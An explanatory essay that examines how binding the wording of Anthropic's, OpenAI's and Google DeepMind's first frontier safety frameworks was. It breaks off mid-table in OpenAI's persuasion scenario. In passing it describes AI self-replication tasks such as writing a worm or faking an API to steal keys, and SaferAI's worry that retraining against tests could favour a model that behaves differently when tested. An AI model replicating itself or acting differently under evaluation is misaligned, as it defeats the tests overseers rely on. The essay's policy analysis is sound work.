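# How Binding Was the Language of the First Frontier Safety Frameworks? Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

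## What were the first frontier safety frameworks, and what makes a sentence in one binding?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. These are capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) published the first frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

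Anthropic (2023) came first with its 22-page Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the longest of the three at 27 pages, though tables of risk levels and a mock scorecard fill much of it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (FSF) appeared on 17 May 2024 and is seven pages long, including a final page of acknowledgements.

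The companies introduced these documents in different terms. Anthropic announced "a public commitment to a concrete framework", OpenAI offered "a living document" about its processes, and Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory" and hoped to have it in operation by early 2025. The three frameworks share a design, and commentators often discuss them together, but whether the companies made the same kind of promise depends on individual sentences.

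### The if-then design

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained the design in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer that makes an if-then commitment promises to have certain mitigations (measures that lower the risk) in place if a model has a certain capability. It also promises to delay the model's release or further development until those mitigations are ready.

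Karnofsky's worked example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. Under his commitment, a developer could release such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer could store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone with a copy can strip out the safeguards. A developer that could not meet those conditions should not release or keep the model. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first warning signs.

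The frameworks deal with two kinds of stop because withholding a model from customers does not prevent its theft. A company can halt deployment (making the model available for use) or development (training it further).

Developers cannot observe a dangerous capability directly, so they run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. A realistic test of weapon-making would itself be dangerous, so they use easier substitutes, such as biology exam questions. The trigger for a promise, meaning the event that brings it into force, is therefore usually a test result. A careful developer chooses a result that suggests the capability is near, so that the promise takes effect early. The company that made the promise may also choose, run and interpret the test.

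Each company filled in the design in its own way:

- Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered ladder that borrows loosely from the US biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level pairs a set of capabilities with the safeguards they require, and Anthropic wrote that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind.
- OpenAI planned to rate models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, once without safeguards (the pre-mitigation score) and once with them (the post-mitigation score). It set one ceiling on the post-mitigation score for deployment and a higher one for further development.
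- Google DeepMind listed Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose heightened risk without mitigations. It wrote that it would form a response plan once a model passed tests that give early warning of such a level.

Karnofsky found that all three frameworks overlapped a good deal with his own example. He also noticed that Google DeepMind, unlike the other two companies, had not specified which mitigations went with which capability level.

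Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about AI can all accept them. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon will expect real safeguards soon, while those who expect them in the distant future, or never, will expect the commitment to require little beyond some testing. But because a conditional promise requires little until its condition is met, readers have little besides the wording to judge it by when it is first published.

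### Where the idea came from

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, describes the commitments as non-binding.

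The commitments covered testing, but not what a company would do with the results. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* observed that the companies had not explained how the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, would inform the decision to deploy a model. Without an if-then commitment, which ties a test result to a decision, a company could find something alarming in testing, release the model anyway and still have kept its word about testing.

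The companies took up a version of that idea from ARC Evals, which later became METR. ARC Evals had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies, where "scaling" is a general word for making AI systems more capable. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, and published its own policy a week before ARC Evals explained the general concept in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In that account, a good policy covers five things: limits (the observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe), protections (the protective measures the developer needs), evaluation (the procedure for catching warning signs), response (what the developer does if capabilities outpace protections), and accountability (how outsiders can verify and criticise all this).

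ARC Evals suggested that a developer could reserve the right to continue scaling if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, as long as it openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. ARC Evals also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks, and wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

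The British government added mild pressure. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the Technology Secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, 2023). On the same day, the government issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what good policies might contain. The first item on its list was "responsible capability scaling", in which developers would in advance specify risk thresholds and commit to particular mitigations at each one, and would prepare to pause if those mitigations were missing. The government said the guide should not be read as policy that companies must enact.

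The later frameworks acknowledge these precedents. OpenAI presented its framework as one more way of meeting the July commitments and commended other organisations for publishing RSPs. Google DeepMind cited the British guide, ARC Evals, Anthropic and OpenAI in a single footnote. None of these precedents imposed an obligation. All three frameworks were voluntary, and Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that its policy was a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". Each company therefore chose its own verbs. The British guide recommended preparing to pause, which is a weaker commitment than promising to pause.

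### Three senses of "binding"

Anthropic expected its requirements for the next safety level, ASL-3, to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It probably meant "binding" as an economist would, that the requirements would actually limit what it could do. Arguments about whether a framework binds its author tend to use the word in a different sense, and at least three senses are easy to confuse.

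A sentence can be binding in its wording, which means that its author has promised something definite enough for a reader to check later whether the author kept the promise. This doesn't require a judge or inspector. If a friend promises to return a book on Friday, you will know by Saturday whether they did.

Another concerns the organisation, which may have procedures and roles that make it comply even when compliance is burdensome: an official who checks compliance, a board that must approve exceptions, a channel for staff to report breaches. Anthropic provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI provided for a Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership made the final decisions, which the board could reverse. ARC Evals included such mechanisms, along with outside scrutiny, under accountability, one of its five components.

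A sentence is binding in the remaining, legal sense if a court or regulator can order the company to comply with it or punish the company for not complying. No law required the three companies to publish their first frameworks, although California has since required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A text can be binding in one of these senses and not in the others. Legal force adds little to a vague sentence. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, but the framework contains only hopes, the regulator has little definite to enforce. A definite promise has some force even without an enforcer, because employees, journalists and customers can see when the company breaks it. These are reasons to start with the wording.

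The wording of a framework does not measure a company's safety. A cautious company with a loosely drafted policy might well behave better than one with a strict policy that nobody follows. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the practical effect of these frameworks depends on how far companies implement them, and that outside assessments of compliance remain limited.

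### Five questions to put to a sentence

The five questions below are a reading aid, not a standard from the literature, though several have counterparts in the guidance from ARC Evals and the British government. The answers don't add up to a score, because one bad answer can be enough to leave a sentence with no binding force, even if it does well on the other four. The example sentences are invented.

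How binding a sentence is depends partly on its verb. A company makes a promise when it writes "commit" or "will". "Aim", "plan" and "expect" express only an intention. If a company wrote "We aim to withhold any model that can design a virus" and then released such a model, it would have missed its aim but not broken its word. "Explore" commits a company only to thinking about something. "Would" is ambiguous. It can be the ordinary grammar of a hypothetical case, where it is nearly as firm as "will", or it can soften a promise into a prediction, and only the surrounding text can show which is meant. The verb's object matters too, since a company that commits to *considering* a pause has kept its promise once it has discussed one, even if it never pauses.

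Whether a sentence is binding depends partly on whether an outsider could tell that its trigger has occurred. "If a model becomes too dangerous, we will stop training it" has a firm verb and a clear response, but nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could say when the model had become too dangerous. The British guide recommends that developers define thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Even a precise threshold is of limited use to the public if only the company sees the test results.

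A sentence is more binding if it fixes the response in advance. "If a model passes the test, we will take appropriate measures" rules out almost nothing, since an internal memo might count as a measure. By the time a model passes the test, the company has spent a great deal on it and competitors may be close behind, so the company has a strong motive to decide that a mild response is appropriate. It has less room to do that if it settled on a response well beforehand.

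Whether a sentence is binding depends partly on how much it leaves to the judgement of the company that wrote it. An invented example is "We will not release a model unless we are satisfied that it is safe." Contract lawyers call a promise illusory when performance is entirely up to the person who makes it. "I will pay you if I feel like it" creates no obligation. The comparison is limited, because the frameworks are not contracts and judgement is different from whim. A company that honestly believes its model is dangerous would break its word by releasing it under the example sentence, but outsiders cannot see what the company believes.

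Some judgement is unavoidable, and removing it could make a framework less safe. The British guide warns that the science of evaluation is so young that no set of predefined tests is likely to detect every risk reliably, and it suggests that developers also weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings. A rule that responds only to a listed test will miss whatever the test misses. Discretion weakens a promise if it lets the company be more lenient than its rule, but not if it only lets the company be stricter.

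A sentence such as "We may revise this policy at any time" can undo every commitment before it, because a company that finds a promise inconvenient can amend it and then comply with the new version. All three companies expected to revise their frameworks, which was reasonable given how quickly the science was changing. ARC Evals also accepted revision, but did not want changes to be rushed or opaque. Readers can therefore check who has to approve a change, whether the company must publish it before acting on it, and whether the company can make it after warning signs have already appeared.

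## What did Anthropic promise when it promised to pause?

Anthropic promised to pause in two places in the first version of its policy, in different words. In the better-known promise, on the second page, it wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if the company's ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level. Two pages later, it committed to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had in place. This second promise has no "and/or" and covers only training.

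Much of the argument about the pause depends on the distinction between containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures guard against the dangers of merely possessing a model, above all the theft of its weights. Anthropic used them to decide when it could train a model. It used deployment measures, such as expert red-teaming and automated detection of misuse, to decide when anyone, including its own staff, could use the model.

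In the better-known sentence, Anthropic wrote that its commitment to the ASL scheme "thus implies" a commitment to pause. The commitment to pause therefore comes from more detailed rules later in the document, and it can't be firmer than they are.

### What starts a pause

A test result would trigger a pause. Anthropic named two kinds of dangerous capability for ASL-3, the level above Claude 2's, and described one much more precisely than the other.

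One evaluation was for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to badly protected machines, or setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries. It reaches the evaluation's threshold if it passes at least half of the tasks, or three of the five. Two people reading the same transcripts would probably agree on the result. But Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially.

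The other was misuse, for which Anthropic had published no test. The threshold was a model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks, and Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity experts how to measure that. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared the policy with the British government's guide. It found this threshold too vague to verify, because experts could easily disagree about how to interpret it. An outsider could therefore have checked whether a model had reached the threshold for writing computer worms, but not the one for helping someone make a bioweapon.

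Anthropic designed its tests to give early warning. It aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer" in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as though they were extra computing power. A model that first triggers the warning at one unit of effective compute should become dangerous only at about six. Anthropic also promised to test after every fourfold increase, so a model that just misses the threshold at one unit will be tested again by four units. This leaves some room to keep training while staff run the evaluation. Early warnings will sometimes be false alarms, and Anthropic had to decide how it would respond to them.

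### The response, step by step

Anthropic wrote that it "will follow" this procedure if a model reached an evaluation threshold:

- Step 1: If sufficient containment measures for the next level are in place, Anthropic makes sure they are active and continues training.
- Step 2: If they are not in place, Anthropic pauses training and analyses how dangerous the model is.
- Step 2a: If the evaluation was too conservative and the model is not close to the next level's risks, Anthropic writes new evaluations, updates the policy and resumes training.
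- Step 2b: If the model is close to the next level's risks, Anthropic does not resume training until it has defined the next level and put its containment measures in place.
- Step 2c: If the model has already passed the next level, Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights. A group including the chief executive and the chief information security officer decides whether to delete them.
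- Step 2d: If a model already on the market turns out to be able to pass the evaluations, Anthropic stops supplying it to new customers and checks whether existing uses pose serious risks.

Anthropic has to stop before it analyses, which favours caution because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous to halt the training run. If the analysts cannot decide, neither of the conditions for resuming is met, and on a plain reading training stays paused. Anthropic set no maximum length for a pause.

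The procedure is much less strict for a model that customers already use. They keep access while Anthropic investigates, and even in what the policy calls a safety emergency, Anthropic promised only the minimum extra safeguards needed for "responsible continued service". It expected the safety buffer to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. When it announced the policy, Anthropic likewise assured businesses that the RSP would not disrupt the availability of its products.

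### An example: the alarm goes off before the security is ready

Suppose that in 2024 Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2. Partway through training, the model passes three of the five autonomy tasks in a scheduled test. The ASL-3 security standard requires enough protection that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic's security team is still months away from meeting that standard.

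Step 1 is not available, so Anthropic has to pause training. An employee who saw training continue would know that the company had broken its word. The public probably would not, since Anthropic did not promise to announce a pause and promised to publish evaluation results only after a model's release and "where possible".

If the analysis shows that the model is close to ASL-3 risks, the policy requires training to stay paused until the security work is done, however long that takes. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might move a model down a level if society's defences improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find anyway. But it could not count information made available by other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

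Anthropic might instead conclude that the test was too conservative and resume training before the security is finished. This step (2a) gives the company more discretion than any other in the policy. It requires that the evaluation "is determined to be overly conservative" and that the model "is confirmed to not pose" the next level's risks, but Anthropic did not name who determines or confirms this, and it required no outside reviewer. The only criterion is that a test is too conservative if it leaves more than a sixfold buffer. To show that, someone has to estimate how much further training would make the model dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of its work on misuse.

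There are good reasons to let a company replace a bad test. One of the five sample tasks is to add an administration page to Flask, a common tool for building websites, which a harmless model could do. Without a way to replace such tests, Anthropic would have committed itself to pointless pauses and had a motive to write tests that no model could trigger. It also had to publish the revised policy, with its board's approval, before training resumed, so the decision would be public. But my invented 2024 team would be judging the test while an expensive training run stood idle, when the company would have the most reason to want the test to be wrong.

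### When are the safeguards ready?

A pause ends when the containment measures are in place, so the promise depends on how definite those measures are, and Anthropic described them in softer language. In the main text it wrote that it "will implement" security measures "designed to" stop thieves, so it didn't quite promise that the measures would work. It also wrote that it "will limit access" to its training techniques, but in the same paragraph it said that full separation of access to its code "remains a goal".

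The security appendix is looser still. In it, Anthropic committed to "security themes", which it described with a mixture of "should" and "must". At ASL-3, for example, physical security "should involve sweeping premises for intrusions", while storage of sensitive weights "must be centralized and restricted". A reader could treat every item as a requirement, because "We commit" introduces the list, or could equally treat the "should" items as good practice. Anthropic called the list a summary and promised a fuller one after the research organisation RAND had published a report on securing model weights. Until then, Anthropic had a lot of room to decide whether its measures were "sufficient".

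Some critics concluded that the security condition could never force a real pause, because Anthropic can complete the required work whenever it spends enough money, whatever its models turn out to be capable of. Defenders replied that training has to wait if the capability arrives before the security, and that the design is meant to let a company avoid pausing by finishing the security early. Anthropic made the same case in its announcement, where it described solving safety problems as a way to "unlock further scaling".

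Some evidence suggests that the condition affected Anthropic's behaviour even without a pause. Anthropic reported in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that around 8% of its employees were working on security or related areas, and that the policy's targets had been especially valuable in helping its security team set priorities. The critics still have a point, since hiring security staff does not show a willingness to stop.

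Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" and to document and test its internal procedures, including the one for pausing training. Anderson-Samways and colleagues valued this planning because a company unprepared for the cost of a delay may be less willing to accept one. The financial promise has a firm verb, but Anthropic named no reserve or budget, so outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping the promise.

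Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic said it would forecast a model's capabilities before each training run, but that these forecasts were "not hard commitments" and served only to inform people such as its executives and board. Since Anthropic explicitly exempted its forecasts, it presumably expected readers to treat its other promises as hard commitments.

### Does "and/or" let Anthropic keep training?

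Soon after publication, some readers objected to the "and/or" in the best-known sentence. In ordinary usage, "A and/or B" is true if only B is true. The promise is therefore hardly a commitment to pause, since Anthropic could keep it by delaying a model's release while continuing to train more powerful ones in private.

The reply is that the sentence summarizes two separate triggers, one for training and one for deployment. If the security for ASL-3 is ready but expert red-teamers can still get dangerous help from the model, Anthropic may continue training but must delay the release. If the security is not ready, Anthropic must stop training. The missing safeguard determines the response, so Anthropic cannot choose the more convenient one.

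The rest of the policy supports this reply. Neither the promise about containment measures nor step 2 of the response policy has an "or". Anthropic's explanation of the safety buffer describes the intended result as "pausing training and deployment of that model" unless the corresponding safeguards were ready. A week later, METR used "and/or" in the same way when it defined a responsible scaling policy by the conditions under which deploying or scaling would be too dangerous, so the phrase was probably shared shorthand.

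The objection is partly right, since once its security is in place, Anthropic may keep training a model that it could not safely release, until the model trips the tests for ASL-4. That will worry people who fear what a very capable model might do inside the company more than people who mainly fear misuse by customers, for whom the release matters most. Anthropic did, however, also apply its deployment measures to internal use.

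### What Anthropic told governments and the public

Anthropic's own descriptions of the pledge are further evidence of what it meant. They also vary in strength.

When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the ASL system "implicitly requires" it to temporarily pause training more powerful models if scaling outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The word "implicitly" is odd because the policy spells out this commitment, though the policy itself also uses the phrase "thus implies". In the same announcement, Anthropic called the commitments a "current best guess".

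In its answer to the British government that October, Anthropic gave the pledge more prominence, calling it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic repeated the "and/or" sentence almost word for word and, a few paragraphs later, the phrase "implicitly requires".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the firmest version of the promise at the AI Safety Summit on 1 November. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until the company has the necessary safeguards ready. The "not" applies to both verbs, so a listener would have understood that Anthropic would stop training as well as withhold the model. Amodei also set a stricter limit than the policy did on what a released model could do. He said an ASL-3 model "must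 never" give out information that operationally increases the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, even to expert red-teamers. The policy's test was that red-teamers had to fail to get information good enough to significantly enable catastrophic misuse.

Later summaries follow the stronger reading. In May 2024 Anthropic committed to "pause training or deployment if necessary" so that models with the relevant capabilities would be "only trained, stored and deployed" under the ASL-3 standard. Delaying the release alone would not achieve that purpose, which removes the ambiguity. In the same post Anthropic admitted that the original policy was ambiguous in some places, without saying which. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, describes the first as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm"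 without adequate safeguards.

A speech or a summary can't change the terms of a policy, but Anthropic repeatedly explained the ambiguous sentence in its stronger sense, including to an audience of governments. That makes the weakest reading of "and/or" hard to defend.

### Is a promise to write rules later a promise?

In September 2023 Anthropic had defined safety levels only up to ASL-3. It promised to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and explained in brackets that this meant before it continued training beyond the point where the ASL-3 evaluations were triggered. The definition of ASL-4 is also on the list of ASL-3 containment measures. So in the example above, Anthropic would have had to publish what counts as ASL-4, as well as finish the security measures, before training could resume under step 2b.

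How much Anthropic had to publish is less clear, because it described the promise in several ways. In some passages it promised a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them. In another it promised more broadly to "define ASL-4". According to a footnote, a level's name refers primarily to a set of safety measures, so on this broader reading Anthropic also had to publish what it would do if the tests found those capabilities. The announcement supports the broader reading, because Anthropic wrote there that it had not yet written its ASL-4 measures and had committed to writing them before it reached ASL-3. Amodei told the summit that ASL-4 had to be "rigorously defined" by then.

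Critics doubted that either version constrained anything. Anthropic could meet the deadline with a short post that set a lenient threshold and promised somewhat better security, and then carry on. The promise did not require Anthropic to solve any particular safety problem. Defenders largely accepted that this part of the policy was a promise to write the rules later, but argued that waiting was sensible because nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good ones for systems so far ahead.

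Both sides can be right, because Anthropic could not train past the ASL-3 alarm without first publishing something that outsiders could criticise, but it was free to decide how strict that would be. The policy contains some ideas for ASL-4, including outside audits and an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine Anthropic's safety measures, but Anthropic introduced these as a guess and a "possible sketch". Even careful readers could mistake the sketch for a promise. Anderson-Samways and colleagues listed it as tentative in one part of their analysis, but wrote in another that Anthropic "commits" to making the affirmative case.

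Uncertainty about what Anthropic had promised caused a dispute in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Critics accused it of not having defined ASL-4, and Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, replied that the policy then in force clearly specified the thresholds.

### Does the policy strictly require a pause?

A later, broader criticism is that the policy never strictly required Anthropic to pause. Anthropic could revise the policy, so any pause would last only until the company decided to lower the requirements. The ASL-3 safeguards were vague, and Anthropic did not need an independent analysis showing that they made the risk acceptably low. People who understood the policy as a promise to pause until it was safe therefore overestimated Anthropic's commitment.

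Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a pause in the ordinary sense that Anthropic would have broken its own rules if it had kept training after a model tripped a test without either the required safeguards or a finding that the test was wrong. Anthropic could amend those rules, but they applied until it did. The policy did not guarantee that following them would make a model safe.

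When Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked there, addressed the misunderstanding in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), written in a personal capacity. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and committing to pause even if no other company did. "Anthropic is responsible for that," he wrote. He added that a substantial voluntary pause had not been one of his core goals in 2023. He had wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which could happen even if the commitments were not ironclad.

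Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise away key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. The warning in version 1.0 is very narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 1.0 did not include the broader exception for dangerous competitors that ARC Evals suggested a week later, and its footnote on rivals' models suggests the opposite. Readers who took the 2023 text as a promise to pause even if other developers did not were reading it correctly, whatever the people behind the idea hoped for.

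## What did OpenAI's post-mitigation rules forbid?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* has two rules about which models the company may release and which it may keep improving, but no promise to pause. The deployment rule is that only models scoring "medium" or below after mitigation "can be deployed". The development rule is that only models scoring "high" or below after mitigation "can be developed further".

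### The two scores

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. Each model got two scores in each category.

The pre-mitigation score describes the worst that testers can get out of a model without safeguards, using prompts written for the purpose and versions of the model given extra training in the particular misuse. The post-mitigation score comes from running the same evaluations on a version with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI planned to repeat the evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

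Both rules turn on the post-mitigation score, so OpenAI may release a model with alarming abilities if its safeguards keep users from reaching them. One bad category is enough to block a model. For weapons, the rules work out like this:

| Post-mitigation score | What the model can do (abridged) | May OpenAI deploy it? | May OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Help no more than textbooks and search engines do | Yes | Yes |
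| Medium | Help existing experts create a known threat | Yes | Yes |
| High | Help someone with basic training create a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | No | Yes |
| Critical | Help anyone create a known threat, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do the production work itself when connected to equipment | No | No |

### Prohibitions and pledges

"Can" in these rules means "may". OpenAI's wording is as strict as a club rule that "only members can vote", which forbids everyone else to vote. If OpenAI had released a model that it had scored "high" after mitigation, it would have broken its rule as clearly as Anthropic would have by continuing to train without its required safeguards.

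OpenAI's prohibition is tighter than a pledge to pause in two respects. First, a pledge to pause takes effect only when a test result triggers it, so a company that doesn't run the test never has to pause. On a literal reading of OpenAI's rule, an untested model has no score of "medium" or below, so the company can't deploy it. Second, OpenAI set separate ceilings for release and training, which avoids the problem that Anthropic's "and/or" caused.

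In other respects it is looser. OpenAI used the word "commit" only once in setting out the two rules, when it committed to "ensuring there are sufficient mitigations in place" for a model heading towards "critical". Development stops if it fails to do so. The development rule also applies to each model separately, so OpenAI could halt work on one model and start training another, at least until it forecast the same score for that one.

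OpenAI clearly hoped to avoid pausing. It asked its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, to look for mitigations that were as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety, and it called pausing "the last resort (but potentially necessary) option". Under Anthropic's procedure, by contrast, training stops before the analysis begins.

Early readers nevertheless took the rules as firm. Axios reported at the launch, in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, that OpenAI would stop developing a model if it couldn't get the risk below "critical". In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Akash (2024) praised the company for being relatively concrete about what would make it pause. Akash was about 80% confident that policymakers and other non-experts would find the text much clearer than Anthropic's. The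 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both now offered "real and costly commitments", though he thought neither document was adequate yet.

### Was "medium" a limit or an aim?

In the framework's section on scoring, OpenAI wrote that it was "aiming" for a post-mitigation score no higher than "medium", and in the same sentence counted this among its "baseline commitments". The word "aiming" makes it harder to read the deployment rule as a promise, since a company can miss an aim without breaking a promise.

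The two passages agree if the aim covers every model OpenAI has, including those still in development, and the rule covers only models it deploys. OpenAI allowed itself to keep developing a "high" model, so it could hardly promise that no such model would ever exist, but it could aim for that. This seems the better reading, since the rule is stated plainly in both the introduction and the section on governance, while the aim appears in a passage about how to run tests. But OpenAI didn't explain the difference, and someone in the company looking for a way around the rule could have quoted the sentence that states the aim.

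### What counted as deployment

OpenAI also gave a longer version of the deployment rule. If a model reaches a "high" pre-mitigation score, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company "will not continue with deployment of that model" until there are "reasonably mitigations in place" to bring the post-mitigation score back to "medium". "Reasonably mitigations" is a grammatical error, and OpenAI may have meant "reasonable mitigations" or mitigations that were reasonably sure to work. Neither reading weakens the rule much, because no test could prove that safeguards will work, and the shorter version has no such qualifier.

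The words "not continue" could matter more. If someone found a better way of prompting a model already on sale and its score rose to "high", then on a plain reading OpenAI would have to add safeguards or withdraw the model. That is stricter than Anthropic's rule for released models, but OpenAI described no procedure for it. In written feedback on the framework, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, asked OpenAI for, among other things, a policy on models that become more dangerous after release as prompting and fine-tuning improve.

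In brackets after the rule, OpenAI added that "restricting deployment to trusted parties" could be an effective mitigation. So the rule might still have let OpenAI supply selected customers with a model that was too dangerous to release to the public. That is defensible for some dangers, since a vaccine laboratory is less likely than an anonymous user to misuse a model that understands viruses. But it doesn't fit the scoring method well. The post-mitigation score is supposed to come from running the same tests on a safeguarded model, and limiting who can use the model doesn't change how it performs in those tests. Someone would have to decide how far the restriction lowered the score. Mowshowitz could accept trusted parties as a mitigation for weapons and perhaps for cyberattacks, but not for persuasion or autonomy unless the group was very small and OpenAI took precautions such as cutting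 the model off from outside networks.

The rule probably did not cover OpenAI's internal use of a model. In a footnote, OpenAI defined deployment as ways of "releasing a technology for external impact", so its own engineers could apparently use a "high" model every day. Anthropic's deployment measures, by contrast, covered internal use. Akash thought the gap most serious for autonomy, where "high" describes a model that can carry out open-ended machine-learning work amounting to a significant step towards improving itself. Such a model could speed up AI research dangerously without being released. Other readers asked whether OpenAI could pass a model to Microsoft, its commercial partner, without that counting as deployment.

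### What counted as development

The development rule has an exception and a condition. The exception is that the rule "should not preclude safety-enhancing development". OpenAI needed some such exception because the only way to lower a "critical" model's score may be to train it further, for instance to refuse requests. But safety and capability improvements are not sharply distinct, as Mowshowitz warned. Training a model to follow instructions better, for example, may make it both safer and more useful to an attacker. OpenAI did not say who would decide which development counted as safety-enhancing.

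The condition is harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote that it "would" also concentrate on solving the safety problems and "only continue with capabilities-enhancing development if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that this was safe. This could be an extra requirement, so that even after safeguards have brought the score down to "high", OpenAI must satisfy itself that further training is safe. It could instead be an exception that lets OpenAI make a "critical" model more capable if it feels assured. The words "also" and "only" favour the first reading, as does the flat prohibition at the start of OpenAI's paragraph. On either reading, the people who must be assured are those who want to continue. Mowshowitz thought the decision whether to continue was the most important in the framework and one on which "it is easy to fool oneself in the moment".

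Mowshowitz mainly objected to letting mitigations count at all at this level, because a model that can break into almost any computer is dangerous while it is still in training, before anyone has added safeguards. He wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further training might take a model's underlying abilities to "critical", whatever its safeguards were. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by committing to have the mitigations ready "by the time we reach that risk level", and a forecast was enough to start the process, but the rules still allowed the underlying abilities to become critical.

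OpenAI added that, to protect against such a model, "we need dependable evidence" that it would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless someone told it to. This is the framework's only requirement about a model acting on its own initiative, and OpenAI did not say what evidence would be dependable. "Need" is also a strange verb for a rule, because OpenAI was acknowledging that the evidence was necessary without quite promising to wait for it.

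### Who decides that the safeguards work?

The rules barred OpenAI from releasing a model with a post-mitigation score above "medium", and from making a model more capable if it scored "critical". These scores were OpenAI's own judgment of its safeguards. Its Preparedness team designed the evaluations, ran them and kept the scorecard, and its leadership made the final decision.

That may matter more because the framework sets no standard for the mitigations that lower a score. It only lists some possible ones, such as refusals and removing dangerous material from the training data. The sample scorecard is a template, with "X%" where the results would go. In it, a model that could complete some freelance jobs online with assistance can complete none after mitigation, and Mowshowitz wondered what safeguard could have achieved that. He had a similar doubt about the sample for persuasion. If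 the safeguard is to refuse political requests, the model may be as persuasive as before about everything else.

Akash described a wide range of measures that would count as mitigation. OpenAI could retrain a model until PhD students in a test could no longer trick it into giving weapon designs or, at the strict end, wait until it had a fundamentally better understanding of how its models work.

SaferAI explained why this gap might increase the danger. Suppose developers hit a threshold, go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, change the training data a little and try again until the model scores below the threshold. Evidence suggests that such late changes leave a model's underlying abilities mostly intact. Repeating the process also selects for models that do badly on the tests rather than models that are safe, and in the worst case it could favour a model that behaves differently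 when tested. A model could also end up just below the threshold in all four categories at once, which SaferAI thought might be more dangerous than exceeding it in one. SaferAI preferred methods that remove dangerous knowledge outright, or that predict it early enough to build in safeguards from the start of training, but acknowledged that these needed more research.

### Scenario 1: a model that is too persuasive

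OpenAI's framework ends with two hypothetical scenarios. In one, a newly trained model turns out to be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a level OpenAI defines as "high" risk.

| Step | What happens | Who judges |
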